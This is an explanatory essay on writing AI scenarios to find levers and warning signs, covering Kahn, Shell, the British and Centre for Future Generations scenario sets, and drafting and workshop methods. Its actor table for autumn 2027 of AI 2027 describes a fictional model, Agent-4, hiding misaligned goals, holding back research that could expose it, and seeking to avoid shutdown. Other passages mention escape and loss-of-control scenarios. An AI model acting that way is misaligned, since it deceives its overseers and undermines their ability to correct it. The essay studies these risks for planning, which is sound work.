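# Writing scenarios to find levers and warning signs in advanced AI development

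## What scenario-writing is and what it is used for

Scenario-writing means describing in detail one course that events could take over the coming years, with actors, dates and causes, so that readers can prepare for it or try to change it. American nuclear strategists adopted the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell did so around 1970. Since 2021, researchers and governments have also written scenarios of advanced AI, meaning systems that may come to match or outdo people at most mental work. These scenarios are meant to help people decide what to do now and what to watch for, even though nobody can predict which future is coming.

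### Terms

A *scenario* is a concrete, step-by-step account of one way the future could go. *Scenario Analysis in Spatial Impact Assessment*, by Torrieri and Nijkamp, divides it into a picture of the present, a picture of the future and a path of events that joins the two. The path matters most to anyone looking for places to act. In Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* (April 2025), for example, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research, China steals one of the models, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has built a system far beyond human ability that does not share its makers' goals.

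A *forecast* states how likely an event is or when it will happen. Kokotajlo and Alexander attach one to their story, in which AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks in the course of 2027. They call this pace roughly their median guess and add that it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. That range runs from ten weeks to five years, and the story can show only one point in it.

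A *branch point* is a moment in a scenario when a decision or event determines which of several paths the scenario follows. For example, Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a stronger one. They know that OpenBrain will tighten its security after a theft and that they may not get a second attempt.

A *lever* is an action open to a named actor that would change the outcome of a scenario. OpenBrain's defences at that stage of the story could not stop a determined foreign state, so a candidate lever is for its executives to make them strong enough to do so before the company has a model worth stealing. The writer still has to argue that this would change the outcome.

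A *warning sign* is an observable event or measurement that makes one scenario more likely than its rivals. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the policymaker scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, defines a development that could serve as one: AI agents that can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. Good evidence of such a speed-up would count in favour of a story like *AI 2027* and against a story in which progress stalls.

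A scenario can lay out who acts and in what order, even when its writer thinks it improbable. A forecast that AI will automate most AI research by a certain year gives a planner a reason to hurry, but doesn't show who could respond or how. Scenarios and forecasts are easy to confuse because a detailed story with dates reads like a prediction.

### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what their user needs to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a chosen target.

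A predictive scenario follows the course that its writer thinks most likely, or the most likely course after some specified event (a "what-if" scenario). Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, say the aim of this way of thinking is better preparation. *AI 2027* is a predictive scenario, since Kokotajlo and Alexander present it as their best guess. Readers can compare its dated sequence of events with the news and notice early when the world departs from it. But a single best guess does not describe the alternatives, so a reader who sees one of its events come true still does not know whether the same event would have occurred in a quite different story.

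Researchers disagree about whether forecasts count as scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues include them because many practitioners do, but acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two founders of the method, would have disagreed. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) likewise describes scenario-writing as a method that aims for plausibility rather than prediction.

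Exploratory scenarios normally come in sets that together cover a range of possible futures. Some describe only forces outside the user's control; others also include what the user might do. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British civil servants, is of the first kind. It deliberately leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that a department can test how a policy it is considering would fare in each future. This makes the set useful for testing levers, but readers must come up with the levers themselves. The Office also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is, so a department that cannot prepare for all of them will have to get probabilities from somewhere else.

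Normative scenarios start from a goal and work out how to reach it. If the goal is achievable within present institutions, the writer looks for ways to adjust them, but if those institutions stand in the way, the writer often starts from the desired end state and reasons backwards, a technique called backcasting. One normative scenario is *AI 2040* (July 2026), subtitled *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". A normative scenario identifies levers directly by listing what particular actors would have to do, but it gives no assurance that they will do it. It also depends on a prediction, because a plan has value only relative to what would happen without it. In *AI 2040*, the prediction is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would otherwise arrive in 2030.

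One study can contain more than one kind of scenario, as Börjeson and colleagues note, and a study meant to influence AI development probably has to. Kieslich and colleagues think exploratory scenarios are the most suitable for anticipating the effects of AI. That seems right for finding warning signs, which are used to tell which of several possible futures is developing. Someone choosing among levers will eventually need a goal as well.

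### From nuclear war to the oil market

In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Millett (2014) traces the use of scenarios in planning to Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, much like film synopses. He used them to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some much better than others.

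Kahn and Wiener later explained the method in *The Year 2000* (1967). Toffler's *The Futurists* (1972) credits that book as the source of the text now available as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a long enough scenario gives the analyst a feeling for events and for the "branching points dependent upon critical choices". The seven uses they listed include breaking the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present and forcing the analyst to deal with details that abstract discussion lets everyone skip. They also proposed scenarios as artificial case histories for subjects with few real ones. The arrival of superhuman AI is such a subject, as nuclear war was.

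Critics had already complained that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn and Wiener answered that nobody uses a scenario to predict, and that an unrealistic scenario is the fault of that scenario, not of the method. Their reply is fair, but it does not cover scenarios offered as best guesses, which include several of the best-known AI scenarios.

Pierre Wack brought the method into business. Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios* that he became interested in Kahn's approach while working for Shell's French company. He tried it on two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. Two outcomes for each made four scenarios, which he admits helped nobody decide anything. A later set of four, made for the whole Shell group and presented to top management, was consistent and covered a wide range but also led to no action.

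Wack's team then examined the interests of the main actors. They compared each exporting country's oil reserves with the revenue it could usefully spend, and found no country with both large reserves and plenty of use for the revenue. Those with the largest reserves would therefore have little reason to pump as fast as the West's growing demand required. This made a shortfall in supply almost certain, though the question had seemed open before. Wack calls this a predetermined element, meaning something that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which will affect cities downstream within days.

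In September 1972 the team showed Shell's managers two families of scenarios. In one, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow be found, to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. Its "three-miracles" scenario required large discoveries in every oil province at once, exporters willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to cover them. The real disruption came in autumn 1973, well before the scenario's date.

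The presentations impressed Shell's managers, but in the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard. Wack concluded that he should aim to change how decision-makers pictured the world, rather than to produce a good document. His account of this failure is stronger evidence than his account of the method's success, because he ran the department himself and could not show how Shell would have done without scenarios.

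By 1973, Wack's team at Shell regarded a rapid rise in oil prices as certain and built scenarios around what was still open, which was its date, its size and the reactions of the various players. Their scenarios therefore rested on a firm prediction, which qualifies Harvard Business Review's (2013) claim that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. The writer of an AI scenario also needs to separate what is certain from what is open, but has less to go on. Shell's planners could look up a country's reserves, but no comparable figure exists for how hard it will be to automate research.

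Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes Wack as saying that scenarios have two purposes. The protective purpose is to anticipate and understand risk. The entrepreneurial purpose, which he thought more important in the long run, is to discover options the reader was previously unaware of. Looking for warning signs serves mainly the protective purpose, and looking for levers mainly the entrepreneurial one.

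### Scenarios of advanced AI

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like" as a blog post in 2021. The Centre for Future Generations describes it as a single detailed timeline that traces AI through growing computing power, better algorithms and the incentives of institutions. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story up to artificial general intelligence and beyond, but he later said he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

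In October of the same year the research group AI Impacts described a collective effort of this kind. The purposes listed in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) are worth setting out, because they show what a short story can do for a field that argues mostly in abstractions:

- to check that abstract views about the future of AI, especially claims about extinction and claims about safety, have plausible concrete versions;
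- to develop better intuitions by thinking possible scenarios through;
- to notice themes that recur across stories and may deserve wider study;
- to fill out the range of plausible futures with illustrations, and so reduce bias;
- to keep a collection for others to use.

The most demanding use of scenarios is to test a view about AI. If someone holds that AI will probably end in disaster, or that a certain policy would prevent it, and nobody can write a believable story in which that happens, there is some reason to doubt the view. At AI Impacts, participants drafted a story, asked for comments on its realism, and revised it repeatedly until few objections remained. This process removes blunders but cannot show that a story is likely, because commentators may share the writer's assumptions, and AI Impacts had no systematic way of choosing an unbiased selection of stories. The group had held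 two small workshops by the time of the post.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo resumed the scenario work he had stopped, this time with a team, the AI Futures Project. They drew on extrapolated trends, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. They warned that the scenario was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI begins to accelerate its own development.

The British Government Office for Science developed a first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. In June 2026 it replaced that set with *AI Scenarios 2030* because it judged that AI and geopolitics had both changed too much. The new set has five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption stays limited, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. The Office suggests using the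 scenarios to stress-test policies, plan for contingencies and provide early warning.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project moved from forecasting to planning with *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years. The group thinks the scenario is plausible enough to aim for.

A useful scenario can be very short. Kieslich and colleagues asked residents of the European Union to write about 300 words each on how generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, might harm the news in five years' time. Each story needed a setting, characters with motives, and a plot that led to some impact. The researchers analysed 119 responses from news consumers, technology developers and content creators, and collected remedies as well as harms. They asked a wide range of people because experts tend to share blind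 spots, a problem that also affects a small team writing one long scenario.

### The order of the work

Someone who writes a scenario in order to find levers and warning signs has these tasks, roughly in this order:

1. choose which futures to write about;
2. write each one step by step;
3. find the assumptions on which it rests;
4. look for levers at its branch points;
5. test those levers in other scenarios;
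6. choose warning signs that tell the scenarios apart;
7. decide in advance who will react to each sign, and how.

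## Choosing which futures to write

A scenario writer first has to choose between a single detailed path, a path that splits into several endings, and a set of separate, contrasting futures. Each extra future leaves less time to describe the others in detail. Finding levers depends mainly on that detail, because the reader has to see who could act and when. For warning signs, the writer mainly needs contrast between futures, because a sign has to help the reader tell which future is more likely.

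### One path, several endings or a contrasting set

A scenario that follows a single path can include particular actors, dates and decisions. Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" does this, and the Centre for Future Generations took early cues from it about which factors to track, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations. A single path is much less useful for finding warning signs, because it includes no alternative future that a sign could be evidence against. The writer also can't learn from it whether a lever that helps in one future would do harm in another.

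A branching path keeps one opening and varies what follows. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, progress has slowed by early 2027, and a company called FrontierAI stakes its strategy on one last, very large training run. In the ending "A bright winter", the run brings modest gains, investors withdraw, and most people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a research collective breaks that model's safeguards, which sets off a wave of automated hacking. Because the two endings share a history, a reader can trace their differences to the result of one training run. But nobody chooses that result, so it can be a warning sign but not a lever. The levers come later, and only in "Decentralised mayhem", when the rival decides to release its model and governments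 decide not to restrict such releases.

The shared opening makes early warning signs harder to find. Two of the Centre for Future Generations' other scenarios, "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race", have the same projected scores up to 2027 on a test of how well AI systems do machine-learning research. In both, the computing power used in the largest training run also starts out growing by a factor of 3.25 a year. Someone who tracked only these two measures would have no early indication of which scenario was unfolding.

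A set of contrasting futures provides the alternatives that a single scenario lacks, and a range of conditions in which to test a lever. But it usually leaves out the chain of events leading to each future. The Government Office for Science's scenarios, for example, mostly describe the world in 2030. They include a few dated events along the way, such as a market correction in 2028, but little about who could have decided otherwise. For finding both levers and warning signs, the best compromise is probably a small set of contrasting scenarios with one or two written out in full.

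### Morphological analysis

Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures, as in Wack's first attempt at Shell. Morphological analysis extends this to more uncertainties than fit on a two-by-two grid. The analyst lists the uncertainties, gives each a few possible outcomes, forms every combination and discards those whose outcomes contradict each other.

The Government Office for Science built its 2023 scenarios this way, with help from more than 70 experts. The team chose five critical uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns it and who can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Choosing one outcome per uncertainty gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each the outline of a possible future.

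To find incoherent futures, the team asked whether each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties could occur together. Five uncertainties form ten pairs with four combinations each, so this takes 40 questions, more than the 32 needed to check every future separately. But each question is easier because it concerns only two outcomes, and a single "no" eliminates eight futures. With more uncertainties, the method also takes fewer questions. Nine would require 144 instead of 512.

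The checks left 13 futures. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote these up as narratives. The vote is harder to defend than the checks, because anyone can dispute a stated reason for calling two outcomes incompatible, but voters may leave out a future simply because few of them find it interesting.

For the 2026 revision, the Office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty. It had been part of adoption, which mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. There are now six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5 relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

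| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good. For distribution, a 5 means that many companies and countries compete at the leading edge and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are about as good as private ones. In Open Frontier, this creates broad economic opportunity but also gives criminals powerful tools.

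The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy show why the extra uncertainties are worth including. AI is equally capable in both and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. To tell these futures apart, a British official would have to track something other than tests of what AI can do, such as how many displaced workers find jobs or how many companies can still afford to train a leading model.

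### How the choice of factors shapes the set

The Centre for Future Generations used the same technique and made different choices. It began with 25 parameters that could alter important decisions about AI and reduced them to nine, each of which is either true or false at the end of a scenario:

- AI agents can reliably do common, well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps;
- AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold;
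- safeguards prevent large-scale misuse;
- developers have a method for giving AI systems their own goals that works even when people can no longer judge the systems' output;
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one;
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others;
- a very large model is available for anyone to download;
- the American and Chinese governments are both running huge projects to beat each other;
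- at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI.

The nine factors had to be as independent of each other as possible, so the Centre dropped "upstream" factors, which matter mainly because of what they cause, and "downstream" factors, which mostly follow from the rest. It counted job losses as downstream, reasoning that they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The Government Office for Science instead treated labour displacement as a separate factor. It wrote two scenarios with equally capable AI but very different job losses, in effect arguing that displacement does not simply follow from what AI can do. An employment ministry would need displacement treated separately, but a reader concerned with war or loss of control might not.

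The discarded parameters are worth keeping on a separate list, because a filter that produces a tidy set of futures can remove the levers and warning signs a reader is looking for. For example, the Centre set aside as upstream whether AI companies can protect their models from thieves. Company executives can change this, so it is a candidate lever. The downstream parameters it set aside include job losses and the number of weekly users. These are consequences that an observer could measure, so they are candidate warning signs.

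The Centre for Future Generations checked two or three parameters at a time and removed any of the 512 combinations that its team found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Some of these exclusions are disputable. The team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would treat AI as a security priority only if AI was rapidly improving itself. But Open Frontier, a scenario in the British set, comes close to such a world. In it, progress slows, AI does not fully automate its own research, and tensions between America and China run high.

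The team also ruled out any future without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China is under a year. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese, so the rule also discards a future in which China leads by a year.

The team left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models do not lead to large-scale misuse, because it wanted a manageable number and thought the scenarios with misuse were more useful to policymakers. It said that likelihood was not the reason. The misuse scenarios may be more useful to policymakers, but the set does not show how open release could go well.

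The team grouped what remained into about ten archetypes, which became five core scenarios with two endings each:

- Plateau: A bright winter, or Decentralised mayhem;
- Big AI: The agent economy, or Silicon blackmail;
- Diplomacy: Licensed utopia, or Unstable pause;
- Arms Race: Hot war, or Multipolar world;
- Take-off: The cognitive revolution, or Loss of control.

The Centre for Future Generations sorts the five scenarios for readers by whether AI that automates research brings fast or gradual progress, and by whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Some of the endings came from criticism of the drafts. Arms Race originally led to open conflict, but outside experts argued that the rival states might settle into a long and wary standoff. The Centre kept both endings because it thought they called for different policies, which is a good reason to include a second ending. The resulting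 set combines five contrasting scenarios with paired endings that show what a late difference can do.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, likewise builds scenarios from "strategic parameters", its term for the factors that most influence how AI turns out. Its staff were among the experts who commented on the Centre's drafts, as were Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Convergence Analysis also founded an informal network in which groups criticise each other's scenarios. These exchanges catch mistakes, but they also make agreement between the groups about which factors matter weaker evidence than it looks.

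### Variety instead of likelihood

Neither the British set nor the Centre's comes with probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing the likeliest futures to write up, because even the most probable detailed scenario is unlikely to happen as written, and preparations for one specific scenario rarely work well in others. It gives the example of an influenza pandemic, which topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations for influenza did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

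They propose instead to choose scenarios that vary along dimensions fixed in advance. Their study covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no dimensions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the dimensions are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. One combination is widespread access, intangible harm and no self-improvement. A writer who relied on intuition might never think of such a scenario, which is far from the familiar story of a single runaway system.

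Without such a scheme, a collection tends to fill up with whatever worries people at the time. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 National Planning Scenarios, from which the government derived a list of the capabilities it needed. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism. If a planner counts the scenarios in which a measure helps, a measure against terrorism can score 12, while one that helps in all the other emergencies can score no more than three. The mix of scenarios can therefore give terrorism four times the weight of all the other emergencies combined, even if nobody judged it to be that important.

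Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the dimensions in advance makes a bias visible but doesn't remove it. A different team would pick different dimensions, and the method can't produce scenarios that fall outside them. When several candidates fitted the same combination, Mengesha's team chose the more severe, which skews the collection towards catastrophe. The team also compared its library with the five British futures. By their own first-pass judgement, every scenario could occur in at least two of the five, but the library as a whole fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A comparison like this takes little effort and can reveal a bias in a new set that its writers hadn't noticed.

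The dimensions may matter more than the classes of threat. When the team rated which government capabilities each scenario would require, scenarios within a class differed about as much as scenarios from different classes. This result is tentative because the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

### Measuring how different the futures are

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) defines the diversity of a set of scenarios precisely enough to check. The Polyscene program generates scenarios from a formal description of a subject, which lists the actors, what each of them wants, and which events can happen under which conditions. The analyst names the drivers, which are the factors whose final values distinguish one future from another. Two scenarios count as different only if they end with different values on at least one driver. A set's diversity is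 the number of distinct endings in it, or zero if any ending is repeated.

The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The two drivers are whether the oil-exporting countries stay united and whether the Middle East is at war. In one story, war breaks out, the exporters then split, America resupplies its ally and its economy grows. In another, the exporters split before the war begins. Both end with divided exporters and a region at war, so they count as one scenario. A story in which the exporters stay united and impose an embargo during the war is a second scenario. Polyscene also rejects any story that ends with the drivers where the organisation already expected them, in this case with united exporters and a region at peace.

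Abdelwahed and colleagues then ran the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. The drivers were the 15 possible wars between pairs of these countries, and each story could have at most five events. The program found eight distinct endings, and across these endings five pairs went to war. Three of the five did fight by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. This match is encouraging, but the researchers built the model after these wars and present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test.

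A second trial shows that counting endings overlooks how they come about. For a manufacturer that receives parts through the Suez Canal, the program produced an ending in which shipping lines divert to another route, as they did from December 2023. In its story they diverted because the canal was blocked, but in reality they did so because ships were being attacked. A planner working from that story would have looked for ways to clear the canal when the ships needed protection. Since Polyscene keeps only one story per ending, it can discard the one that contains the useful lever. Counting endings is a reasonable test of a set meant for preparing for outcomes, but someone looking for levers should also ask whether the futures come about in different ways. In the British set, for example, AI progress slows in Slow Burn because of limits on computing power, data and current designs, and in Open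 Frontier because a conflict disrupts supply chains.

### Signs of a badly chosen set

The most common fault in a set of AI scenarios is probably that the futures differ only in speed. Readers can learn from such a set how much time is left but not how to use it, and its warning signs all measure the same thing. The writer can check for this by making a table like the one above, deleting the column for AI capability and seeing which rows still differ. The Government Office for Science's five futures pass this check, since no two of them match on the remaining scores. If the Office had stopped at its three broad trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, its scenarios would have differed in little besides speed.

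The same table shows whether two factors always move together. Take-Off is the only British future that scores above 3 for capability, and it also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. The set therefore includes no future with very fast progress under good control, so a department that works from it cannot study what would lead to one. The department may also start to treat every jump in capability as a sign of lost control.

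If a set has a slow, a medium and a fast scenario, readers are likely to treat the medium one as the forecast and ignore the others, especially if it is also the pleasant one. Augmented Growth, which the Government Office for Science added to balance risks with opportunities, carries this risk because it combines middling capability with the best scores for security and cooperation. Transformation Economy offers some protection, because it starts from the same capability and turns out much worse for British workers. Writers can also do what Wack did at Shell and spell out what has to happen for the comfortable future to arrive. In Augmented Growth, dangerous AI incidents frighten countries into improving safety and cooperating, so anyone who plans for it is counting on incidents that are serious enough to change policy but don't end an economic boom.

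## Writing a scenario step by step

After choosing a set of futures, a writer has to work out how the world could get from today to each of them. Most writers of AI scenarios do this by moving forward in time. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo describes writing a history of 2022, treating it as fact, writing a history of 2023 that followed from it, and so on to 2026. Requiring each year to follow from the one before makes it harder to add a convenient event that has no cause.

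### The drafting procedure

With a few additions from later groups, the method comes to this:

1. Choose a start date and write down the facts as they stand then: what the best AI systems can do, who owns them, how far apart the competitors are, how well they protect their models, and what governments know.
2. List the main actors. For advanced AI these are usually the leading companies, the American and Chinese governments and, later in the story, the AI systems themselves.
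3. Move forward by a fixed interval, such as four months.
4. For every actor, write what it knows at that point, what it wants and what it does. Then write what results, including for people who had no say.
5. Repeat until the story reaches an end, or until there is no longer any reason to prefer one next event to another.
6. Ask critics for the least plausible step, and rewrite everything from that step onwards.

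Equal intervals force the writer to account for periods in which nothing dramatic happens. The AI Futures Project's scenario contest received about 15 entries, most of them poor. Kokotajlo complained in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that some left out large parts of the timeline. In one, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. The writer may need shorter intervals as events speed up. *AI 2027* covers 2025 and 2026 in steps of roughly four months, then moves to single months. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that speeds up AI research fifty times. At that rate, a four-month step would cover more than 16 years of research at the old pace.

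The table below applies the fourth step to one moment in Kokotajlo and Alexander's story. It is autumn 2027, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

| Actor | Knows | Wants | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's safety team | Several odd test results suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company | To stop using Agent-4 until the team understands it | Writes a memo and asks to go back to the older Agent-3 |
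| OpenBrain's chief executive | The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close | To keep the lead | Proposes more safety training and monitoring, at almost full speed |
| The White House | AI keeps improving faster than it expected, and the memo has leaked | Control over OpenBrain without losing to China | Sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the work |
| The Chinese government | An American model may be out of control | To slow OpenBrain down | Spreads propaganda against American AI and joins calls for a pause |
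| Agent-4 | Its goals differ from the company's | To gain influence and avoid being shut down | Does most of its work well but holds back on research that might expose it |

The "knows" column keeps the writer from letting actors use information they don't have. Readers of *AI 2027* know that Agent-4 is scheming, but the committee has only a handful of ambiguous tests, and a competitor is two months behind. If the committee members acted on what the reader knows, they would shut the model down, and the story would miss the difficulty that real officials might face. Filling in "wants" before "does" also helps, because a writer who picks the action first can easily invent a motive to fit the plot.

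A writer who starts from a set of contrasting futures knows how each story has to end, and may be tempted to force the steps. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote their first ending, in which OpenBrain races on, without aiming at any particular outcome. For the second, they returned to the committee's decision and asked what would most probably leave humans in control. Looking for the most probable route is a fair way to write towards a fixed ending. If every route requires somebody to do something unbelievable, the writer should consider dropping that future from the set.

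### What happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking two questions at each step. One of them, "What happens next?", prevents a story from stopping at a goal. Many strategies for AI, for instance, amount to America building human-level AI before China does. The essayist Gwern, whom the post quotes, asks what America would then do with its lead if China responded with a crash programme that needed a year to catch up. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, offer China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth. The strategy leaves this open, so whoever writes the scenario has to choose.

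The other question is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. This is close to what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. To check for this, a writer goes through the actors one at a time and asks whether any of them has an obvious better move. For example, if two countries have signed a treaty to stop an AI race, each probably still has reasons to look for a way around it, and the draft should show what stops them.

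The test can also reveal moves the writer overlooked. While he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulled ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. He realised that competitors a few months behind would then have a new reason to demand safety rules and transparency, whatever they had said before.

One commenter objected that governments often ignore their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls. The commenter argued that if Xi Jinping mocked Trump on television for being timid about AI, American policy would change a great deal even though American incentives would hardly change. The AI Futures Project replied that it does not claim the world is in equilibrium and uses the question as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently from its incentives, that counts against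 the plan but does not rule it out, provided the writer argues why this actor will probably depart from its interests in the way required.

This reply is reasonable. A writer could answer the objection by counting pride, fear of embarrassment and domestic politics among a leader's interests, which is often realistic, but any action passes the test if the list of interests is long enough. A writer can partly guard against this by writing down what each actor wants before the plot requires the actor to do anything, and by asking whether the actor has behaved this way before. The second check is the reader's own standard, since he would assume rational behaviour only from a country with a steady record of it.

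Another commenter pointed out that scenarios contain unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide. A pause might serve a country's interests and still not happen because no official has the legal power to order one. For each major decision, the writer should therefore say which person or body makes it and who could overrule them.

### From a vague sentence to a concrete passage

"America and China agree to pause AI development until it is safe" sounds like an event in a scenario, but it leaves out nearly everything the writer needs to know. A concrete version might begin like this:

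> In March 2027, neither America nor China has an AI system that can replace its best programmers. Their leaders sign an agreement to train no model larger than the largest one already in use. American intelligence officers suspect that China will train a larger one in a hidden data centre, and Chinese officials suspect the same of America. Each government wants equipment that can show whether a building full of chips is training a large model, but nobody has built any that both sides trust.

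The rewriting raises the question of how either government would know that the other had stopped. The AI Futures Project faced this problem when drafting a similar pause. It wanted the agreement to come before either country had a superhuman coder, an AI system better than the best human programmers, but then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. The team added an earlier crash programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly. This made the story more consistent and changed what the team thought people should work on now.

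The passage still doesn't explain who decides when AI has become safe enough to end the pause. A writer can treat each remaining abstract word the same way, starting with those that someone's decision depends on.

### Workshops for writing and criticism

As part of its collective drafting in 2021, AI Impacts held an online event on 25 and 26 June. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to write "plausible future histories" and attack the implausible parts of each other's. For example, a critic might ask whether the American government would really do nothing at a certain point, or ask for more detail on why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents. Participants did not need literary talent or realistic views about the future, and they could come only to criticise.

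Participants understood the task differently. Kokotajlo recalled to Sun that some, including him, wrote timelines of dated events, while others wrote fiction about a day in someone's life in 2035. Such fiction can show what living in a future would be like, but it skips the decisions that led there. An organiser who wants levers should therefore ask explicitly for a dated sequence. *What 2026 looks like* began at this workshop, but Kokotajlo estimates that he worked on it half-time for two months before publishing it in August.

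In a later workshop, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped to organise, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, and then revised it in a group of three. To guide the discussion, group members estimated how their own forecasts would change if the early stages of someone else's scenario came true. According to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, nearly all of the 23 people who returned a feedback form thought the event was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers concluded that it might be better to spend a much larger share of the workshop on writing. Lifland thought the main benefit was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. The respondents had chosen to attend, and nobody compared their scenarios with ones written alone, so the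 survey does not show whether the format improved their work.

A student AI safety group at Harvard changed the format. Members read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small groups. The group dropped the step of estimating how likely superintelligence and disaster were at the end of each other's stories, which the organisers thought was an improvement. It also added forecasts of seven measures of AI performance, which were too many for the time available. The organisers would have preferred about three.

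Kokotajlo has since run a shorter exercise that is easy to copy. People write for three hours, then read each other's work for an hour. At one event the organisers taped the scenarios to a wall in order from the fastest developments to the slowest. Two people can then look for the date when their scenarios diverge. They may find that they agree about the next three years and disagree only about whether AI research then accelerates sharply, which is a much better starting point than a general argument about whether AI is dangerous.

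### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, every actor has a player who decides what it does and looks out for its interests. The AI Futures Project says its exercises therefore produce stories that are roughly in equilibrium. A lone writer has to imagine the American president, the Chinese leadership and a rival company in turn, and can easily forget that one of them would object.

The AI Futures Project had run its exercise, a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, more than 30 times when it wrote its *About Us* page. The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this date because they consider it the last point where their scenario is close to a solid prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures. Most games end with superintelligence, which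 follows human intentions in some games but not others. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

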